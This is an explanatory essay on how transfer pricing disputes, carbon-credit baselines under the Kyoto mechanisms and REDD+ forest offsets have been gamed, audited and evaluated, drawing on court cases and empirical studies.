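On appeal, Coca-Cola argues that the IRS couldn't abandon the formula retroactively and without notice. Its lawyer pointed out that the IRS still applies 10-50-50 to 11 of the 18 affiliates, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up*. The government answers that each tax year is judged separately and that the 1996 agreement protected the company only from penalties. At the hearing on June 25, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit's judges questioned whether the IRS had acted arbitrarily and pressed Coca-Cola on the lack of evidence about how the two groups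 of affiliates differed. The case was still pending when Covington surveyed it in July. Ross thought a win for Coca-Cola could make the IRS more reluctant to settle disputes, since a settlement might bind it for longer than it intended.

Coca-Cola has had to estimate its own chance of losing. It calculates that applying the Tax Court's method to 2010 through 2025 would add about $14 billion to the $6.0 billion it has already paid. It has reserved only $529 million for the dispute because it believes it will more likely than not win.

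### Medtronic

Medtronic makes pacemakers and other implants, and its Puerto Rican subsidiary manufactures them under licence. The licences originally set royalties of 29 percent of sales for devices and 15 percent for leads, the wires that connect a device to the heart. For 2005 and 2006 the IRS treated the subsidiary as a routine manufacturer and sought about $1.4 billion in additional tax. Medtronic replied that the subsidiary did much more than assemble parts, because a faulty implant can kill a patient. It used a licence it had granted to an outside company as its comparable.

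The Tax Court started from that licence and adjusted it. KPMG's *Eighth Circuit* (2025) reports the resulting royalties as 44 percent on devices and 22 percent on leads. Medtronic owed $26.7 million for 2005 and had overpaid by $12.4 million for 2006, so the net bill was about 1 percent of the IRS's claim. The Eighth Circuit vacated this decision in 2018 because the Tax Court hadn't established that the outside licence was similar enough.

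In 2022 the Tax Court tried again, combining parts of both sides' approaches into its own method, which produced a single royalty rate of 48.8 percent. The IRS appealed. In September 2025, two decades after the tax years in question, the Eighth Circuit rejected that rate too in *Medtronic, Inc, etc. v. CIR*. It agreed that Medtronic's comparable was unsuitable but also rejected the Tax Court's method, as Miller & Chevalier's *Eighth Circuit Remands Medtronic Transfer Pricing Case (Again)* recounts. According to EY (2025), the Tax Court must now determine whether adjusting for the differences between Medtronic's subsidiary and the comparables can make the IRS's comparable profits method reliable.

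### Facebook

In September 2010 Facebook entered a cost-sharing arrangement with its Irish subsidiary, which received the rights to Facebook's technology outside the United States and Canada. The subsidiary had to pay for the technology that already existed. Facebook valued this buy-in at $6.3 billion, and the IRS valued it at $19.9 billion.

The IRS used the income method from the 2009 regulations. It assumes that the subsidiary had a realistic alternative, which was to license the technology instead of sharing the cost of developing it. The buy-in is the amount that would make the two choices equally attractive:

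buy-in = value of expected profits under cost sharing − value of expected profits under a licence

Both terms are forecasts from 2010, when nobody knew how large Facebook would become, and both are sensitive to the discount rate. A profit of $1 billion ten years away is worth $295 million today at a discount rate of 13 percent, but only $191 million at 18 percent.

In *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court accepted the IRS's method but rejected several of the inputs the IRS had used, including the discount rate. The court arrived at a buy-in of about $7.8 billion, which gave the IRS only about 11 percent of the increase it wanted. The court was more restrained than in *Medtronic*, where, as Thompson Coburn (2025) noted, it had carried out its own pricing analysis.

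In September 2025, the IRS sought to correct the price of the transferred technology, arguing that profits from it justified a higher payment. It claimed $15.95 billion in back taxes and penalties for 2017 to 2019 from Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to TaxProf Blog's *Meta Contests $16 Billion in Deficiencies in U.S. Tax Court* (2025). Meta petitioned the Tax Court that December. It argues that the May ruling already settled the technology's value and that the new adjustments violate the arm's-length standard. According to Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case*, Meta objects that the IRS is valuing the same property a second time by a different method.

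Meta has a fair point that if $7.8 billion was the best estimate possible in 2010, the company's later success doesn't make the estimate wrong. But the regulations let the IRS revise a buy-in when profits are far from what the investment would normally earn, without having to show that the original forecast was unreasonable. The case could decide how much weight American courts will give to outcomes.

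| Case | Company's figure | IRS's figure | Tax Court's figure | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola, 2007–2009 | No extra tax | $3.3 billion extra tax | $2.7 billion extra tax | Appeal heard June 2026, pending in July |
| Medtronic, 2005–2006 | Licence royalties of 29% and 15% | About $1.4 billion extra tax | First 44% and 22%, then 48.8% overall | Appeals court vacated both |
| Facebook, 2010 buy-in | $6.3 billion | $19.9 billion | About $7.8 billion | May 2025 ruling; new claim for 2017–2019 pending |

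### How large the bias is

These disputes are among the largest and hardest, so they provide little evidence about ordinary prices. Economists have studied ordinary prices by comparing what multinationals charge related buyers with what they charge unrelated ones.

*Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms* (Andrew Bernard, Bradford Jensen and Peter Schott, 2006) used customs records of American exports in the 1990s to compare the prices paid by related and unrelated buyers for the same product, sold by the same company to the same country in the same month and by the same type of transport. Unrelated buyers paid on average 43 percent more. The gap was about 9 percent for commodities and 67 percent for differentiated goods, which have fewer close substitutes and so fewer comparables.

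Most of this gap may be unrelated to tax. A company might charge its own subsidiary less because it doesn't need to earn a profit at each stage, or because unrelated buyers also pay for services that come with the goods. But the gap was about 0.6 percent wider for each percentage point by which the destination's corporate tax rate was lower, so a rate 20 points lower would mean a gap roughly 12 percent wider. This pattern is better evidence than the gap itself, and it fits the idea that exporters underprice goods to move profit to countries with lower taxes.

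*Knocking on Tax Haven's Door* (2018), by Ronald Davies and colleagues, found a much more concentrated pattern using French export prices from 1999. It also allowed for the fact that companies charge different prices in different markets for ordinary commercial reasons. Tax avoidance through these prices cost France about 1 percent of its corporate tax revenue, and most of the loss came from 450 companies exporting to ten tax havens. The study found almost no evidence of avoidance outside the havens. Customs records cover only goods, so neither study captures services, loans or royalties, including royalties on patents, for which comparables are scarcest.

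Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman (2023) tried to measure every channel at once in *The Missing Profits of Nations*. They compared the profits that foreign-owned and local companies earn for each dollar of wages they pay. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies earned about $8 for each dollar of wages, far more than local ones. The calculation is roughly

shifted profit = wages × (foreign-owned companies' ratio − local companies' ratio)

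If local companies in a haven earn 50 cents per dollar of wages, foreign-owned companies that pay $10 billion in wages would normally earn $5 billion. If they earn $80 billion, the other $75 billion is counted as shifted profit. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman added up the shifted profits across havens and concluded that multinationals had shifted 36 percent of their foreign profits in 2015, or more than $600 billion. This estimate also relies on a baseline, because it assumes that without shifting, foreign-owned companies would be about as profitable as local ones. A multinational's Irish drug factory may well be more productive than a local business, but probably not by enough to explain profits of eight times wages.

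Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson (2020) argued in *Double Counting Accounting* that some estimates of profit shifting count the same profit twice. Suppose an American company owns a Dutch holding company, which owns an Irish subsidiary that earns $100. In the official survey of American multinationals, the Irish company reports $100, and the Dutch company may report the same $100 as income from its investment. Adding the two gives $200. Their correction for this reduced one estimate of the American revenue lost to profit shifting from 30–45 percent of corporate tax receipts to 4–13 percent.

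The double-counting objection is strongest against estimates based on that survey. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman rely mainly on profits from production, which exclude income from owning other companies, so double counting should affect their total less. The studies all find more reported profit in low-tax countries than the business done there would explain. Their estimates of this excess differ by a large factor, and prices of goods account for only part of it.

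### Fixed rules

Dividing profit by formula, as American states do, is called formulary apportionment. Suppose the pump manufacturer's group has 90 percent of its property, 80 percent of its payroll and 10 percent of its sales in the United States. With equal weights, the American share is

(90% + 80% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 60%

so the United States taxes $18 of the $30 profit on each pump, whatever the internal price.

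The company can still reduce its tax by moving staff or factories. Austan Goolsbee and Edward Maydew estimated in *Coveting Thy Neighbor's Manufacturing* (2000) that cutting the weight on payroll from a third to a quarter raised manufacturing employment in a typical state by about 1.1 percent, largely offset by losses in other states. Many states have since based their formulas mainly or entirely on sales, because customers are harder to move than jobs. Countries would also be tempted to choose weights that favour themselves. The European Commission proposed a common formula for EU members in 2011 and again in 2016, but the members never agreed to it.

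Amount B, which the OECD published in 2024, is a fixed rule for a narrower problem. It covers distributors that do routine marketing and resale of goods, and sets their operating profit at between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of sales. The exact figure comes from a table and depends on the industry and on how much the distributor spends on assets and operations. The pump distributor would earn between $1.50 and $5.50 a pump, and nobody would need to argue about which comparables to drop.

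Countries can choose whether to adopt Amount B, and some may let companies choose as well. The IRS announced in December 2024 that it intended to make it optional for companies. A company whose own comparables support a more favourable margin could then ignore the Amount B table, just as companies could reject the safe harbours of 1968.

The 15 percent minimum tax, which more than 130 countries endorsed in 2021, takes a different approach by reducing the reward for shifting profit. It applies to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group's effective tax rate in some country is below 15 percent, it owes a top-up:

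top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − an allowance for payroll and tangible assets)

At the current US rate of 21 percent, moving $20 of profit from the United States to a country with no corporate tax saves $4.20. With a full top-up, it saves $1.20. The top-up doesn't change the company's odds of getting caught, and the back tax it would owe if caught falls along with the gain. But the lawyers and the restructuring cost as much as before, so fewer schemes are worth pursuing.

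In January 2026 the countries behind the tax agreed to exempt groups with American parents from its main cross-border charges, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. Those groups must still pay any minimum tax that a country levies on profits earned within its borders. Transfer prices still matter under the new system, because a group that moves profit from a country with a 25 percent rate to one with a 15 percent rate owes no top-up and saves ten cents in tax on each dollar it moves.

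## Emissions baselines under the Kyoto Protocol, 1997-2012

Under the Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, most industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits, but projects there could earn credits under the Clean Development Mechanism. Industrialised countries, and individual companies in Europe, bought these credits to help meet their own limits.

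Under the Clean Development Mechanism, neither the buyer nor the seller of carbon credits had a reason to challenge a high baseline, because it gave the seller more credits and the buyer a cheaper supply. The mechanism relied on paid auditors and a United Nations board to challenge baselines instead. In transfer pricing, by contrast, the tax authority has a reason to challenge a company that adjusts its prices in its own favor, because the authority loses money.

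### From baseline to credits

A project went through five steps:

1. The developer wrote a design document. It set a baseline, using a method the UN board had approved for that type of project, and argued that the project was additional.
2. The developer hired an accredited firm to check the document.
3. The UN board, called the Executive Board, registered the project or asked for a review.
4. The developer ran the project and measured its emissions. An accredited firm, again hired by the developer, checked the measurements.
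5. The board issued one credit for each tonne by which measured emissions fell below the baseline.

Developers could claim credits for a single period of ten years, or for seven years with two renewals.

Suppose a wind farm generates 150,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If the other power stations on the grid emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the baseline is 135,000 tonnes a year. The wind farm emits nothing, so it earns 135,000 credits a year. A meter measures the farm's output, and grid data largely determine the emissions rate. But if the developer would have built the farm without the credits, it should earn none. For most power projects, additionality (whether the project depended on the credits) therefore mattered much more than the rest of the calculation.

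### The tests for additionality

*How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (Cames, Harthan and colleagues, 2016), a study for the European Commission, examined how developers used the three main tests.

The barrier test required project developers to identify an obstacle other than low profit, such as a shortage of skilled staff. Outsiders found these claims hard to verify, and Cames and colleagues recommended abolishing it as a separate test.

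The common-practice test was a check on the other two. From 2011, a technology counted as common practice if it accounted for more than 20 percent of similar-sized plants in the country and more than three plants in total. But the count left out other projects in the mechanism. If a country had 140 power plants of similar size, including 100 wind farms, and 95 of the wind farms were earning credits, the test would ignore those 95. Wind would then account for 5 of the remaining 45 plants, or 11 percent, and would not count as common practice.

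More than three quarters of projects used the investment test. The developer usually had to show that the project's rate of return without credits would be below a benchmark. In China, 99 percent of wind projects used a benchmark of 8 percent, which came from a 2002–03 government rule on refitting power equipment. A state-owned company that could borrow cheaply and would accept a 6 percent return would build a wind farm that returned 7 percent without credits, but the farm would still count as additional because its return was below 8 percent.

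A developer could also get a project's expected return below the benchmark by adjusting the forecast. Suppose a wind farm costs $100 million and should earn $10.5 million a year, after running costs, for 20 years.

| Assumptions | Cost | Yearly income | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's honest estimate | $100 million | $10.5 million | 8.4% |
| Income 5% lower | $100 million | $10.0 million | 7.7% |
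| Income 5% lower, cost 5% higher | $105 million | $10.0 million | 7.1% |
| The same, plus 135,000 credits a year at $10 | $105 million | $11.3 million | 8.8% |

On the honest estimate, the farm's return exceeds the benchmark, so it should get no credits. Two small changes to the estimate make the farm look unprofitable without credits and profitable with them. Under the rules, developers were supposed to show how the return responded to changes in the main inputs. In this example, 10 percent more income would raise the return from 7.1 percent to above the 8 percent benchmark. But in a random sample of 30 projects, no developer varied two inputs at once, and nearly all dismissed even a 10 percent change in one input as implausible.

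For most Chinese wind farms, developers reported returns of 6 to 7 percent without credits and 8 to 10 percent with them. With credits, very few farms fell just below the 8 percent benchmark and many were just above it, although the rules didn't require developers to show that credits would raise returns past it. Developers assumed credit prices of up to €17 for about 70 farms with low returns, which would have missed the benchmark at the median assumption of €10. Some of the bunching may have occurred because developers had little reason to apply if credits couldn't make a project profitable. The unusual credit prices are better evidence that some developers chose inputs to get the result they wanted.

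Some developers also admitted using one investment analysis for the mechanism and another for their lenders. The lenders' version was the closest thing to a second record of what the developer believed. The mechanism's rules did not require developers to declare that their information was true. Cames and colleagues recommended that developers confirm the two versions matched.

### A by-product worth more than the product

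The mechanism's most notorious projects had little trouble showing additionality. They were at factories making HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for some plastics. Making it produces a small amount of HFC-23, a waste gas that plants can burn. Burning the gas costs money and earns nothing, so most plants in developing countries would have released it unless they were legally required or paid to burn it.

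Under the Kyoto rules, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In October 2004 Schneider, Graichen and Stricker (2004), in *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects*, put the cost of destroying it at 30 to 80 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A plant's gain from credits is then

net credit income per tonne of refrigerant = waste rate × 11,700 × (credit price − destruction cost)

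where the waste rate is the tonnes of HFC-23 produced per tonne of HCFC-22. At a waste rate of 3 percent, each tonne of refrigerant comes with 0.03 tonnes of HFC-23, which is worth 351 credits. If a credit sells for $10 and destruction costs 50 cents, the plant gains 351 × $9.50, or about $3,300. Schneider and colleagues estimated that a tonne of the refrigerant cost about $1,700 to make and sold for $1,500 to $2,000.

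| Waste rate | Credits per tonne of refrigerant | Net income at $5 a credit | Net income at $10 a credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 468 | $2,106 | $4,446 |
| 3% | 351 | $1,580 | $3,335 |
| 1% | 117 | $527 | $1,112 |

At the time, the approved method used a default rate of 4 percent. Schneider and colleagues calculated that, at that rate and with credit prices above about $4, a company could profit by building a plant and burning the waste gas, without ever selling the refrigerant. They warned that the rules would probably cause more emissions than they prevented, and suggested that an international fund pay to destroy the gas instead.

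The board kept the projects but narrowed the rules. Only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could take part. A plant could earn credits only on refrigerant output up to its highest annual level in that period. The waste rate used to calculate its credits was 3 percent or its own lowest annual rate, whichever was lower. These precautions were sensible, but at a 3 percent waste rate and $10 a credit, the waste gas was still worth about twice as much as the refrigerant.

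Michael Wara brought the problem to wider attention in *Nature* in February 2007. He found that HFC-23 accounted for almost 30 percent of the credits on the market. Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007) reported that the largest volume of reductions came from a small number of factories in China and India, and that the scheme was wasting billions of dollars. Wara's complaint would have applied even if every baseline had been correct, because buyers were paying the market price for cuts that cost a small fraction of that price.

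### What the plants did

The campaign group CDM Watch reviewed 163 published monitoring reports from these plants. Before the scheme, their waste rates had ranged from 1.64 to 5.44 percent. Once they were earning credits, most plants ran at or just above the highest rate for which they could claim. CDM Watch argued in its *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) that so many plants were unlikely to have done this by chance.

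Two plants provided a better test because each reached its annual limit on refrigerant output early and for a time could earn no credits, whatever its waste rate. Both plants' waste rates fell well below the creditable level during these periods and rose again when credits were available. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) reported the same pattern.

One of the two was the Changshu Haike plant in China, whose lowest annual waste rate before the scheme had been 1.64 percent. Its rate averaged 1.1 percent over five months in 2008 and 2009. Waste rates also depend on a plant's output, but the *Note on AM0001* by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the board's technical advisers, reports that Changshu's output was normal in those months. If the plant would have run at 1.1 percent without the scheme, about a third of the credits it earned at 1.64 percent were spurious.

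Plants' output also followed the crediting rules. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of refrigerant a day until it reached its annual limit, then slowed or stopped, and started again on the first day of its next crediting year. The CDM Methodologies Panel counted twelve plants that stopped at the limit. Demand for refrigerant is unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have had to rise and fall with each plant's crediting year.

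However, some plants received no credits for some of the gas they destroyed. Six produced more refrigerant than they were allowed to claim for, and plants whose waste rate had never been below 3 percent could claim for only part of their waste. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* reported an estimate that this under-crediting roughly cancelled out the over-crediting. This estimate is a serious defence of the scheme's effect on the climate, but not of its cost. Destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008. The 19 plants eventually received more than 540 million credits, about a third of the mechanism's total.

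### How the board and the EU responded

The board suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010 after its advisers confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011). It then considered cutting the creditable waste rate to 1 percent, or to 1.2 percent for plants whose uncredited production lines also destroyed their waste gas (CDM Executive Board, *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001*). The proposal moved away from baselines based on each plant's own history and towards a fixed one. At 1 percent, a plant that let its waste rate rise would earn no extra credits, and at $10 a credit the waste gas would be worth less than the refrigerant. Cames and colleagues later judged that the revised method adequately addressed the perverse incentive.

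Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that stricter baselines wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Suppose a company can build a plant that emits 1,000 tonnes a year, or 100 tonnes if it destroys its waste gas. Its next best investment would emit only 50. The plant is worth building only with credits, so the CDM's board would like to announce that it will refuse them. But once the plant exists, issuing credits cuts its emissions from 1,000 tonnes to 100, so the board issues them. The company expects this and builds the plant. In this model, the board knows the true baseline and still ends up crediting a plant that emits 50 tonnes a year more than the alternative.

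Calel's model overstates the pressure on the board to issue credits, however, because it counts only the plant's own emissions. If the board issues 900 credits and the buyers use them to emit 900 tonnes more, total emissions are 1,000 tonnes, the same as if it had issued none. The real board had also kept newly built HCFC-22 plants out of the scheme. But Calel identified a real difficulty with penalties that undermine the regulator's own goal.

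In June 2011 the European Union, the main market for the credits, adopted a regulation banning those from HFC-23 projects and from projects destroying nitrous oxide at factories that make adipic acid, a raw material for nylon. The ban applied from January 2013, although Carbon Mechanisms' *EU bans industrial gas credits from the ETS* (2011) noted that companies could use existing credits until the end of April 2013. The EU didn't have to prove that any particular baseline was wrong, but the ban also excluded credits for genuine cuts.

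### Three Russian projects

Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's second project scheme, operated between countries that both had emissions limits. The host country gave up a tonne of its own allowance for each credit it issued, which in principle gave it a reason to reject inflated claims. But Russia and Ukraine had far more allowances than they needed, so they lost little by over-crediting.

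Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied three Russian projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, all three removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and increased their production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. The projects then earned credits for destroying that gas.

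Kollmuss acknowledged in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that researchers could not prove fraud. Michael Yulkin, a Russian carbon-market expert, rejected the findings. The timing makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, but to punish the plants, a regulator would still have had to show what they would have emitted without the credits.

The problem extended well beyond these plants. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) concluded that about three quarters of the scheme's credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts. They estimated that the credits might have allowed global emissions to be about 600 million tonnes higher.

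### How many of the cuts were real

Cames and colleagues tried to judge the Clean Development Mechanism as a whole. They reviewed its rules, checked how samples of projects had applied them, and rated each type of project by how likely its emissions cuts were to be additional and not overestimated. They then applied the ratings to 5,655 projects and the credits those projects could supply from 2013 to 2020.

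| Likelihood that cuts were additional and not overestimated | Share of projects | Share of potential credits, 2013–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 85% | 73% |
| Medium | 13% | 20% |
| High | 2% | 7% |

A low rating for wind power means that credits were usually worth too little to decide whether a wind farm went ahead. Some wind farms may still have needed them, so the 85 percent of projects with a low rating is not the share that were fake, although people often quote it that way. The totals also depend heavily on the ratings for wind and hydropower, which make up 77 percent of the projects. If both had received a medium rating, the low group would have fallen to 8 percent of projects and about 10 percent of credits.

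The figures also do not describe the mechanism's early years. In 2007, about two thirds of the credits in the portfolio came from projects whose only income was credits, such as burning waste gas. The share was below a quarter for 2013 to 2020. The early projects gave plants more opportunity to inflate the baseline, but they were more likely to be additional than the later ones, many of which would probably have gone ahead without credits.

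*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) tests the additionality of wind power without relying on developers' own forecasts. It uses data on wind farms in India, where many companies had built without credits. According to Mirova's *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, an earlier version covered 1,346 farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of them in the Clean Development Mechanism.

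Calel and colleagues estimated that at least 52 percent of the credits approved for the Indian wind farms went to projects that developers would very likely have built anyway. They compared subsidised farms with farms that went ahead without subsidy. If a subsidised farm had stronger wind and a shorter grid connection than an unsubsidised one, and was no worse in other respects, its owner would very likely have built it without credits. If it had stronger wind but a longer connection, the comparison was inconclusive and the farm didn't count as wasted subsidy, so the estimate is a minimum.

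This is stronger evidence than the ratings by project type, because it uses what investors did. Its main weakness is that a site that looks better in the data may have problems the data don't cover, such as a land dispute or a reluctant lender. The result also covers only one technology in one country. LSE publicised an extrapolation to the whole mechanism, which it said might have added 6.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That can't be the amount added so far, because each spurious credit allows at most one extra tonne. If 540 million HFC-23 credits were about a third of the total, the mechanism had issued only about 1.6 billion credits.

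### The case for the mechanism

IETA, the carbon-trading industry's main association, wrote to Cames and a co-author that the mechanism's benefits had "far outweighed its shortcomings". IETA (2017) described the mechanism as an innovative scheme that had steadily improved with experience.

Cames and colleagues themselves credited the mechanism with bringing money and new technology to developing countries, finding cheap ways to cut emissions that nobody had looked for, and building institutions useful for later climate policies. Developers also became more open about their inputs. Fewer than half of the investment analyses in a 2007 sample included detailed input data, compared with more than 80 percent in the later sample. But disclosing the inputs didn't stop developers from choosing convenient ones.

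The credit totals also leave out some emission cuts, because after credit prices collapsed, projects kept running their equipment but stopped claiming credits. Buyers therefore could not use those cuts to justify their own emissions. NewClimate Institute's *Impacts of the Clean Development Mechanism* (2015) described this as an unintended and undesirable side effect of the depressed market, not as a success of the mechanism. If a project had needed credits to get built, its uncredited cuts still lowered total emissions. But a wind farm will keep running once someone has paid for the turbines, whether or not it needed credits, so its survival doesn't show that it was additional.

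The best argument for the mechanism may be that it published its design documents and monitoring reports, which let outsiders discover that waste rates changed with eligibility for credits. Transfer pricing files are confidential, so a similar pattern there could go unnoticed for years.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Because developers hired the accredited firms that checked their baselines, a firm with a reputation for strictness risked losing work to its rivals.

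The board disciplined some of these firms. In November 2008 it suspended Det Norske Veritas, one of the largest, after an inspection found faults in its internal reviews and in how it assigned qualified staff. In September 2009 it suspended another leading firm, SGS, over similar concerns. Both regained their accreditation within months. Even after these suspensions for poor procedures, developers continued to choose and pay the firms that checked their projects.

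An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when that changes. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported pollution readings to the state regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported readings they had not taken.

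Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants. The other half continued as before. For the first group, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
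- They had independent engineers repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7 percent of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

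The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution where the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement, and not just a few dishonest firms, caused the false reports. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when they began paying auditors for accuracy, which suggests that the money helped.

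The firms that check carbon baselines could also be assigned at random and paid centrally. The repeat readings are harder to copy, because an engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure what a factory would have emitted without credits. A second firm could make its own estimate, and a large gap between the two estimates would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show which was right.

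In Gujarat, more honest audits also led to cleaner plants. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because of less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

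## Carbon credits since 2013

After prices collapsed in the Clean Development Mechanism, much of the argument over baselines moved to the voluntary market, where companies buy credits to offset emissions that no law requires them to cut. Credits for preventing deforestation make up nearly a quarter of that market, according to *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025). The projects that produce them are called REDD+, for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. The Clean Development Mechanism had excluded these projects, partly because nobody could guarantee that the credits were genuine. Verra, a non-profit that runs the largest register of such projects, set most of the rules.

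### Choosing a reference area

To set a baseline, a developer picked a reference area, usually near the project, and measured how much forest it had lost in the past. The developer then assumed that the project's own land would have lost forest in a similar way. Leaving aside some deductions,

credits = (baseline deforestation − observed deforestation) × carbon dioxide per hectare

Suppose a project protects 10,000 hectares and loses 30 of them in a year. Clearing a hectare releases 250 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

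| Reference area | Yearly loss there | Project's baseline | Deforestation avoided | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along a new road | 2% | 200 ha | 170 ha | 42,500 |
| Part roadside, part interior | 1% | 100 ha | 70 ha | 17,500 |
| Remote interior | 0.5% | 50 ha | 20 ha | 5,000 |

The roadside area gives the developer more than eight times as many credits as the interior area, but it may still be the right choice if the road is about to reach the project.

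Developers could also predict that deforestation would speed up. In *The REDD controversy* (2024), Calyx Global, which rates carbon credits, describes a Tanzanian project on land that had been losing about 7 hectares of woodland a year, with no increase in the four years before the project began earning credits. The project's baseline was a loss of 21 hectares for 2017, 67 for 2018, 257 for 2019 and 547 for 2020.

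Some developers used computer models to predict where forest would disappear, and the models were often very poor. West and colleagues cite an examination of nine projects whose models reproduced past deforestation with at most 11.7 percent accuracy, with three below 1 percent. As in the Clean Development Mechanism, developers hired the auditors, who checked only whether a project had followed the rules.

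### Tests after the fact

Once a project has run for some years, researchers can compare it with forest that nobody was paid to protect, but it is hard to find forest that would have had the same history. One approach is to use a synthetic control, a weighted blend of several unprotected areas, with weights chosen so that the blend matches the project area before the project started.

Suppose a project area lost 20 hectares in each of the three years before protection. Over the same years, area A lost 10, 12 and 14 hectares, and area B lost 30, 28 and 26. Neither area resembles the project, but their average loss was 20 hectares every year. In the first year of the project, A loses 16 hectares and B loses 40, for an average of 28. If the project area loses 22, the project is estimated to have saved 6 hectares.

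This estimate includes events that no developer could have predicted at the start. In 2020, Thales West and colleagues applied the method to 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. Mongabay's *REDD+ carbon and deforestation cuts in Amazon overestimated* (2020) reports that the projects had seriously overstated their results because their baselines didn't properly account for the government's success in reducing deforestation across the region.

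Only one of the 12 baselines followed a trend consistent with its synthetic control. It belonged to the Suruí project, whose developers had drawn on the knowledge of the indigenous people living there and had properly tested their model. Despite its good baseline, the project later failed because illegal miners and ranchers moved into the territory.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (*Science*, 2023), West, Wunder and colleagues then extended the test to 26 project sites in six countries. They reported that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed. Only 18 of the sites had enough published information to calculate their expected credits, and about 6 percent of those credits represented real cuts in emissions.

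### The dispute over the 2023 study

That December, in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) raised objections specific enough to check and called on West and his co-authors to retract or heavily revise their study. Edward Mitchard's company, Space Intelligence, maps forests commercially, and one of his co-authors sat on a Verra advisory group.

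The most technical one concerned the satellite data, which came from a global map of forest loss. The map misses some clearing and also marks some standing forest as cleared. If both errors are equally common inside and outside a project, then

measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In a study of drier parts of Africa, the map detected only 19 percent of real clearing and wrongly marked 8 percent of standing forest as cleared. A project there that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 11. In wet tropical forests, where the map is far more accurate, the same project would appear to have saved about 83.

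The African correction is probably too large for these projects. Mitchard and colleagues noted that applying it would raise one estimate of their effectiveness from 16 percent to well over 100 percent. The projects would then have prevented more deforestation than the baseline included, so either the map was more accurate at those sites or that baseline was also too low.

The objections to the choice of controls are harder to dismiss. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was in dense rainforest, but three of the four areas in its synthetic control were mostly savanna. The project was set up to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the four areas was in a logging concession. Permian Global, which develops forest projects, reconstructed the control for a project near Colombia's Pacific coast and found that the most heavily weighted area was 900 kilometres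 away in the Amazon.

Small changes to the method could also reverse a result. West and colleagues had favoured control areas where deforestation just outside the border was similar to that around the project. With that filter, another Colombian project lost 7,000 hectares less forest than its control, but when Mitchard and colleagues removed the filter, the project lost 2,500 hectares more. Seven projects switched between success and failure in this way. Of 30 controls, 24 failed stricter tests of whether they had tracked their projects before protection began.

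Mitchard and colleagues also found two mistakes in the arithmetic. The original study had compared its results with the 89 million credits developers had forecast instead of the 65 million the projects had issued. It had also included some deforestation from before the projects started. Correcting both mistakes raised the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent.

Verra's *Response to new West et al. study in Science magazine* (2023) objected that the study had drawn conclusions from 24 projects when 93 REDD projects were on Verra's register. That is a good reason not to apply the 6 percent figure to every project.

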